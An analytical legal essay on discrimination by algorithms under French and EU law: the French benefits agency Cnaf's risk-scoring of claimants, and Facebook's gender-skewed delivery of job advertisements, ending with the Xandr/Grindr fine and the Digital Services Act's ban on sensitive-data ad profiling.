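Another problem for the claimants was that Cnaf would not show them the code of the 2018 model, which was the model at issue in the refusal they challenged. France's commission on access to administrative documents had accepted Cnaf's decision to withhold the code because publishing it could help fraudsters. The claimants therefore based their arguments on the 2010 and 2014 versions and asked the court to order disclosure. When Cnaf published its new model, they added a fallback request in La Quadrature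 du Net's *Mémoire en observations*. They asked the court, if it rejected all their other arguments, to at least end the scoring from January 2026, when the new version came into use.

### Is the processing disproportionate?

The claimants say that Cnaf processes an enormous amount of personal data, some of it intimate, for a purpose that cannot justify it. They argue that finding overpayments lacks the constitutional weight that fighting benefit fraud has in France. They also object to criteria in older versions of the score, such as how often someone had logged in or sent an email, which rested on little more than a correlation with overpayments.

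Cnaf replied that the score served to fight fraud, that every variable was directly linked to its purpose, and that targeting made checks more effective. The first claim is hard to reconcile with its own technical note of January 2026, which says that nearly all checks look for mistakes rather than fraud. But paying people the correct amount is also a legitimate aim for a benefits agency, so the claimants need to show more than that the checks mostly look for mistakes. Their argument about effectiveness is stronger, because Cnaf must demonstrate that the processing is necessary, and finding more overpayments does not settle how much intrusion is justified.

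Another objection is that the model looks only for overpayments. Cnaf answered in its *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) that claimants or offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. These estimates come from the random checks and are plausible, since people have a good reason to report a mistake that costs them money. They justify giving priority to overpayments, but they do not cover people who never claim a benefit they are entitled to. Committee members wanted Cnaf to examine that problem next.

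### Does the score make the decision?

To show that the score is itself an automated decision, as in the SCHUFA case, the claimants rely on figures that Cnaf gave the court for checks within 12 months of a score:

| Score | Share of households checked |
|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9–1 | 63% |

The local offices also give inspectors lists ranked from highest to lowest risk. A study that Cnaf commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a claimant was on the list.

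Cnaf says its staff decide which households to check. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) states that inspectors also consider other information and practical matters such as their travel routes. Cnaf told the court that inspectors do not see the score itself, and that 37% of households with the highest scores were not checked within a year.

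That 37% is weaker evidence than it looks, because offices have limited staff and normally had to wait 12 or 18 months between score-based checks. The figure does not show how often an inspector examined a high-scoring file and decided to leave the household alone. There seems to be little discretion at the very top of the list, since the ethics working group noted that offices checked the highest 1% "almost exhaustively". However, the court table mixes different types of check, so it does not isolate the effect of the score.

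Cnaf also argued that a check has no significant effect because it only requires people to answer questions. But an inspector can enter someone's home, look through documents and question the neighbours. The Défenseure des droits, the head of France's equality body, told the court that checks intrude on private life and can be stigmatising.

If Article 22 applies, Cnaf needs an exception. French law allows automated administrative decisions about individuals, but not if they use sensitive data. The claimants argue that this exception is unavailable because the score is not an "administrative decision" under French law. Nobody signs it or sends it to the household, and it only prepares the later decision to open a check. Cnaf had used the same fact to argue that the score was not a decision. The claimants can accept that the score is not a decision under French law and still rely on the GDPR,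 where "decision" has its own, broader meaning.

If the court applied the exception, the guardianship criterion could become a problem. It lowers the score, but it may reveal a claimant's impairment, and the CJEU interprets the term "health data" broadly.

### Indirect discrimination

France's 2008 anti-discrimination law covers far more than the EU equality directives. Its protected characteristics include family situation, disability, place of residence and particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. The claimants say Cnaf's own statistics are enough to shift the burden of proof for indirect discrimination on several of these grounds.

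Cnaf objected that the burden of proof shifts only when identified victims bring the case, and that being a student or receiving housing aid is not a protected characteristic. It also told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant, which is surprising because its statistics department had examined the entire claimant population. The applicants in the case cite CJEU judgments that let organisations rely on the shifted burden without naming a victim. If the Conseil d'État has doubts, they want it to ask the CJEU whether this also applies to the directive on equal treatment of men and women in social security.

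Economic vulnerability may be harder to apply than the claimants suggest. They treat everyone who receives social benefits as vulnerable, but family allowances also go to well-off parents. Low income or dependence on RSA would be a more convincing test.

Cnaf says the differences reflect differences in risk, which the model is meant to detect. Benefits that require frequent income declarations produce more mistakes, and the people who receive them are mostly poor. Cnaf considers targeting necessary because its staff is limited. It adds that the model selects households with no income for checks less often than random selection would, because they have little income to declare wrongly.

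The claimants reply that complicated rules cannot justify checking the people who must follow them. They confuse the aim of the checks with the cause of the mistakes. The Défenseure des droits took a better approach. She called good management of public money and the fight against fraud legitimate objectives, but found that Cnaf had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. Cnaf can probably justify checking single parents more often than other households, since their risk is twice as high. Checking them five times as often will be harder to justify, unless Cnaf can show what a less concentrated selection would cost.

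### Direct discrimination against single mothers

The claimants further allege direct sex discrimination. The CJEU also finds direct discrimination when a criterion is inseparably linked to a protected characteristic. In the 2014 model, a recent separation, divorce or bereavement could multiply the odds by 1.85, and having teenage or adult children raised them further. Between 93% and 95% of single parents who receive benefits are women, so the claimants say that Cnaf knew it was targeting women.

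Cnaf answered that it needs household information to calculate benefits. The claimants rightly distinguish this use from risk scoring. Counting someone's children to pay her the correct amount does not disadvantage her, but using that number to raise her risk score may. Cnaf told its ethics committee that, in the new model, 98% of single-parent families fall into the reference category for household employment, which leaves their scores unchanged.

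The claim about sex still looks weak. Men make up 5–7% of the people the criterion covers, so it is closely linked to sex but not inseparable from it. Single fathers are also over-represented, at about 1% of claimant households and 5% of those checked, although rounding makes the first figure very imprecise. Single parenthood seems to matter more than being a woman, which points to indirect rather than direct sex discrimination.

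Direct discrimination based on family situation is a more serious possibility, because French law protects family situation separately. Even the new model lowers the odds by a fifth for couples in which both partners work, a reduction single parents cannot get. The claimants also object to the model's criteria on adult children and benefit amounts. Cnaf concedes that some variables directly reflect people's economic situation, but considers this unavoidable because most of the benefits prone to error depend on income.

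### Minimisation when every variable is relevant

Cnaf required each criterion to have a reason in the benefit rules, which is stricter than requiring only that it improve the prediction and close to what the British regulator expects of developers. This removed the data on logins and emails, the weakest part of the older versions, and left a short list of criteria that outsiders can examine.

The group differences hardly changed. Single parents made up 43% of the highest 5% of scores under both the 2018 model and the new model for the period before pre-filling. The reasons Cnaf accepted come from the benefit rules, and means-tested benefits have the most rules, so Cnaf can usually explain a variable about poverty. Such a variable may also be very informative about overpayments. In the random checks, 42% of households with more than €250 a month in in-work benefit had a long and large overpayment,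 compared with 11% of those without that benefit. A court is therefore unlikely to find this variable irrelevant to detecting overpayments.

In the model for the period after pre-filling, single parents' share fell to 40%. The two models use different criteria, so the comparison is not exact, but preventing mistakes on the form may have helped single parents more than removing gender from the formula did.

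Minimisation can still apply to the system as a whole. For every household that an office checked in 2024 because of its score, Cnaf scored about 83 each month. This raises the question of whether Cnaf needs to profile all of them to select so few.

### What random checks would cost

The claimants suggest selecting households at random, or having people design criteria for specific kinds of serious fraud. Random selection needs no profile, so family situation and income cannot make anyone more likely to be checked. The ethics working group thought this debate would be hard to avoid, noting that since 2017 the Council of Europe had been urging governments to give up targeting models.

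The cost depends on how many checks find an overpayment. At random, 18% would find one of the long and large kind. Suppose that the score achieves 50%, an invented figure. It then finds 83,000 overpayments with 166,000 checks:

| Selection | Checks | Overpayments found | Single parents checked | Others checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 166,000 | 83,000 | 81,000 | 85,000 |
| At random, same number of checks | 166,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 139,000 |
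| At random, same number of overpayments found | 461,000 | 83,000 | 74,000 | 387,000 |

If Cnaf wanted to find as many overpayments as before, random selection would barely help single parents. It would mostly add checks on everyone else, and Cnaf would check 378,000 households without such an overpayment, compared with 83,000 under the score. If Cnaf kept the number of checks the same, single parents would face two thirds fewer checks, but Cnaf would find 53,000 fewer overpayments.

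Random checks are less intrusive, but they would fail the necessity test from the French rail case if effectiveness means overpayments found per check. They would do better in a wider proportionality review, where less profiling and a more equal distribution of checks could justify losing some money.

A compromise would be a weighted lottery, in which a household with twice the risk has twice the chance of a check. If the risk estimates were accurate, single parents would receive about 27% of the checks instead of 49%, because they account for 27% of long and large overpayments. The lottery would find more overpayments than random selection but fewer than checking the highest-risk households first. It would reduce the inequality but not the profiling, because Cnaf would still have to score everyone.

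Cnaf says it will compare the new model's results with those of random selection and of checking the households that receive the most money. It plans to measure how many checks find an overpayment and how large the overpayments are, and to share its monitoring results with the ethics committee. Those figures would replace the invented 50% and show how much Cnaf gains by concentrating its checks on the same groups.

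## Job advertisements on Facebook

A woman does not notice when Facebook fails to show her a vacancy for a mechanic, whereas a household that Cnaf selects for a check at least finds out when the inspector contacts it. The employer may not have excluded her, because Facebook itself chooses which users see an advertisement. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's selection method discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. Both relied on discrimination law, although data protection authorities had received complaints about the same advertisements.

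### How Facebook chooses who sees a job

An advertiser on Facebook sets an audience, such as all adults in the Netherlands, along with a budget and an aim, such as visits to its website. The budget usually covers only a small part of the audience, so Facebook selects who within it will see the advertisement, a step called delivery. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* explains that Facebook makes this selection as soon as the advertisement is published, probably by using past reactions to similar advertisements to predict who will click. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, by the CNN journalist Dotto, reports that the company wrote in 2020 that it took account of people's "behavior on and off" the platform. Price can also affect delivery. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a job advertisement with a small budget may go mostly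 to men even if women would click just as often.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are in the audience, and the employer can afford to reach 2,000 of them. The platform predicts that men have a 2.0% chance of clicking on average and women 1.5%. Within each group, the individual predictions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the platform picks the 2,000 people most likely to click, it picks about 1,740 men and 260 women, so 87% of those who see the job are men. It can expect 55 clicks. If it had picked the 1,000 likeliest men and the 1,000 likeliest women, it could have expected 53. (All these numbers are invented.)

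The system then uses the men's clicks to make its next prediction, while women who never saw the ad had no chance to click on it. The computer scientist Piotr Sapiezynski told AlgorithmWatch that the mechanism is "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat itself.

### Global Witness's tests

The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook to test who would be shown them. In 2021 it placed four in the UK, linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed, and specified only that UK adults should see them, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. Two years later it repeated the test in the UK, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa.

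According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, the Dutch and French advertisements ran for two days at a time between February and April 2023, and the results came from Ad Manager, Facebook's tool for advertisers. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group had to choose an objective for each campaign, and chose one that told Facebook to show the advertisements to the people most likely to click on the link. The group's only other instruction was to show them to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there.

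The table shows men's share of the people who saw each job advertisement, counting everyone as either a man or a woman. It combines the British results published by Global Witness, the results in its 2023 press release (reposted by Ekklesia), and the Dutch figure for mechanics from Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

| Job | UK, 2021 | Netherlands, 2023 | France, 2023 | All six countries, 2023 |
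|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% | 96% | – | 90.9% |
| Nursery nurse or preschool teacher | 5% | – | – | 21.4% |
| Pilot | 75% | – | 75% | – |
| Psychologist | 23% | – | 12% | – |
| Receptionist | – | 3% | – | – |
| Chef | – | 79% | – | – |

Chance cannot explain the larger gaps. Even if only 100 people had seen the Dutch receptionist job, an audience that was 97% women would be more than nine standard errors from an equal split. The make-up of Facebook's users is a better objection, at least to the six-country averages, because far more men than women use Facebook in India and even a neutral system would have shown every job there mostly to men. But that cannot explain why, in the Netherlands, one job was shown almost entirely to women and another almost entirely to men.

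Global Witness also feared that the algorithm was making existing inequality worse, but the percentages alone do not show this. Women hold far fewer than a quarter of airline pilots' jobs, so they made up a larger share of the French pilot advertisement's audience than of the profession.

Facebook could also have argued that fewer women are qualified as mechanics. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, an American study from 2021, tested this explanation. The researchers ran two advertisements at the same time for similar jobs at two companies, one of which employed a larger share of women. Since the jobs required similar qualifications, both advertisements should have reached a similar mix of men and women. On Facebook, the mix differed in a way that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can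 deliver job advertisements without it.

### The Dutch ruling

In June 2023 Global Witness and the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body. Global Witness also complained to the French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, with the Fondation des Femmes. It asked the data protection authorities in both countries to examine whether Facebook processed data transparently, lawfully and fairly.

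The Dutch institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender. The complaint also mentioned age, but the finding concerned only gender. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute treated the display of vacancies on Facebook as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. This classification may help in other countries too. The EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services does not cover the content of advertising, but the complaint was about who saw the advertisements, not their content.

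The complainants did not need to know how the algorithm worked, and they did not know, because the institute accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, as Dotto quotes from the ruling.

The institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped people and to neutralise the effect, and that Meta had not shown it had done so.

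Meta declined to comment to CNN. In 2023 it had replied to the complaints that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That restriction applies in more than 40 European countries and territories, but it does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. The restriction may even hinder a remedy, since an employer who sees in Ad Manager that 96% of the people shown its vacancy were men cannot buy a second advertisement aimed at women.

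### The French decision

The Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination (translation quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). The quoted wording sounds more like direct discrimination, and the difference could matter in court because direct discrimination is much harder to justify.

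If a court did reach the question of justification, Meta would probably argue that advertisers want clicks. It would then have to explain why it needs such a lopsided audience to get them. In the invented example, showing the advertisement to equal numbers of men and women loses the employer two clicks out of 55. The real loss could be higher, but Meta has the data to calculate it. Meta has also changed how it delivers advertisements before. To settle a case brought by the US Justice Department, it agreed to develop, under court supervision, a system that would reduce disparities in the delivery of housing advertisements. Dotto reports that the company has modified its algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States, but not worldwide.

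The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure that job advertisements were not discriminatory, and gave them three months to report on their measures. Meta disagreed with the decision and was considering its options, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. It is unclear what, if anything, Meta had reported by the deadline in January 2026.

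### Neither ruling binds Meta

A Dutch court would have to consider the institute's findings if the case went further, but Meta does not have to follow them. The French Défenseur des droits has similar powers. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains that the Défenseur can demand information from private companies, but that its decisions are not binding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur can order it to act by a deadline and, if it still does not comply, publish a special report that names it. The Défenseur cannot impose a penalty, whereas the French data protection authority can, as a French law review notes in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés* (2026).

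The complainants could go to court. After the Dutch ruling, they were considering their next steps and were open to working with Meta on a fairer system, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. In France, a law of April 2025 made it easier for associations to bring group actions. The Défenseur des droits also reports that the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, applied the shifted burden of proof to a group action about discrimination against trade unionists. A women's organisation could try bringing a group action with Global Witness's figures.

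### Unequal results with a valid lawful basis

Regulators and courts have argued for years about which lawful basis, if any, covers Meta's personalised advertising. Suppose that dispute is over and every user has validly consented. Facebook could then comply with nearly all the principles of Article 5 and still show the mechanic's job mostly to men:

| Principle | How Facebook could comply |
|---|---|
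| Lawfulness | Users consent to personalised advertising, which covers the use of their data whatever the results for men and women as groups |
| Transparency | Its privacy notice explains that it predicts clicks from past behaviour |
| Purpose limitation | It collects data on clicks in order to select advertisements, and uses them for that |
| Data minimisation | It removes gender and any data that do not improve the prediction |
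| Accuracy | Its records of who clicked on what are correct |
| Storage limitation | It deletes them after a few months, by which time it has newer records with the same pattern |
| Integrity and confidentiality | It keeps the records secure |
| Accountability | It documents all of the above |

Fairness is missing from the table because its meaning is in dispute.

Of the other principles, data minimisation looks the most promising. In October 2024, in a case brought by Max Schrems, the CJEU held that this principle prevents Meta from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, without limits on time or type of data. The ruling protects users' privacy, but the remaining data can still contain the pattern. Removing gender would probably change as little as it did in the American census data, because a record of clicks and followed pages is likely to contain more clues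 to someone's gender than a census form.

Minimisation could even hinder a remedy, since Facebook cannot measure or correct the skew without knowing users' gender. However, gender is not a special category of data, so Meta does not face the obstacle that stops many employers from testing for ethnic bias. Ad Manager already gives advertisers the figures by gender.

Requiring accuracy does not help either, because women's past behaviour may support the prediction that a particular woman is less likely to click.

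### People who were passed over

The GDPR's individual rights depend on people having a reason to use them. A woman who did not see a job advertisement has nothing to prompt a complaint, and she may never learn that the vacancy existed.

If a woman who was not shown a job advertisement asked Facebook for her data, she would receive information such as her clicks and the interests the company had inferred, all of which might be correct. Her file would not normally list the jobs she had not seen, and she could not learn from it how many men had seen them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to tell people why they are seeing an advertisement, but this information comes with the advertisement, so it reaches only the people Facebook selected.

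She might argue that Facebook made an automated decision about her under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), whose final version dates from September 2026, address a similar question about recommender systems, which choose and rank the content in people's feeds. They do not rule out that showing someone particular content can be such a decision, notably if the consequences are serious. Missing one vacancy will rarely be serious enough, but missing most of the well-paid vacancies in her trade for years might be. She would need evidence of that, which her own feed does not provide.

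Global Witness obtained its evidence by paying for the advertisements, which gave it access to figures that no user could have requested under the GDPR.

### The case for using data protection law anyway

Users have one right they can exercise without knowing which advertisements they missed. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must stop without weighing its interests against theirs. But an objection might not get a woman shown the advertisement for a mechanic's job. If Facebook can no longer predict whether she will click, it has little reason to show her the advertisement when the advertiser wants clicks. The model would also continue to learn from everyone who had not objected.

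The fairness principle is a stronger possibility. If unlawful discrimination counts as unfair processing, as the Dutch authority held in the childcare benefits scandal, a regulator could build on the two equality rulings. Several objections to that reading are weaker here. The equality bodies have already determined which groups to compare and which law applies, so Meta could hardly claim not to know what to measure. It also could not argue, as a private lender might, that the rules behind the finding bind only public bodies, because the Dutch institute applied equal treatment legislation that binds Meta directly. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Dotto that the institute's ruling could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change algorithms.

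Meta could still challenge the finding of discrimination, since no court has confirmed it. Procedure would be another obstacle. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish authority would normally lead a cross-border investigation, just as the Dutch authority led the one into Uber. The Dutch and French authorities could contribute and object, but could not usually decide such a case alone.

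An impact assessment might achieve more and require less legal argument. The DSA requires very large platforms such as Facebook to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights. The EDPB considers that the GDPR is likely to require an impact assessment as well if a platform identifies such risks. A regulator could demand to see how Meta had assessed the risk of discrimination in job advertisements, ask for the figures by gender and order regular checks, much as the Italian authority ordered Foodinho to check its customer ratings. The GDPR sets no limit on how unequal the figures may be. But once Meta had recorded a disparity, it would find inaction much harder to defend, and a court could order it to disclose the record.

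In each of these routes, data protection law would mainly provide the means of enforcement. The regulator would still have to take its standard of equality from discrimination law.

### Xandr and the users of Grindr

Data protection authorities can act more easily against advertising when a company had no right to the data. On 2 October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company owned by Microsoft, €8.6 million over the data of Grindr users. Grindr is a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, although it is not in the EU.

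Grindr sold advertising space through real-time bidding. When someone opened the app, Grindr offered the space in an automated auction and sent information about that person to potential bidders. According to EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), Xandr worked for both sellers and buyers in this market. It received at least users' IP addresses, their advertising IDs (codes that advertisers use to recognise a phone) and the fact that they used Grindr.

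The Norwegian authority treated that combination as data on sexual orientation, although no one had recorded whether a particular user was gay. Xandr therefore needed explicit consent. It had not asked for consent itself and relied on the invalid consent that Grindr had collected. The authority held that Xandr was jointly responsible for the processing and should have verified the consent independently. It found breaches of Article 6 for the lack of a lawful basis and of Article 9 for the use of special category data.

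Sharing the data was enough for the authority to find a violation, without showing that any advertiser had treated Grindr users worse, for instance by not showing them an advertisement for flats. This makes the rule effective against a company that had no valid consent. But if Grindr's users had validly consented to Xandr's use of their data, there would have been neither violation, even if an advertiser had then used the data to exclude them.

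### The Digital Services Act's ban

The DSA partly closes this gap. Article 26(3), which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, forbids them to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. The EDPB confirms in its guidelines that the ban applies even if the platform has a valid lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. A dating app that counts as an online platform therefore cannot avoid the ban by asking its users for explicit consent. The ban is binding law, but a court may reject the regulators' interpretation in the guidelines. Because the ban is addressed to online platforms, it may not cover a company such as Xandr that only runs auctions between apps and advertisers.

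The ban does not help the woman who wants to be a mechanic, because it covers only the GDPR's special categories of data, which do not include sex or age. It therefore still lets Facebook use gender to select the audience for a job advertisement, and only discrimination law restricts this.

The ban should offer more protection for ethnic origin and religion, though its limits are uncertain. A platform that puts users in a category called "interested in Islam" and selects an audience from it very probably breaks the rule. A platform whose model uses visits to mosques' pages may also break it, because the CJEU broadly interprets data that reveal sensitive facts. The rule is harder to apply to a model whose inputs, such as first names, postcodes and taste in music, reveal religion only in combination.
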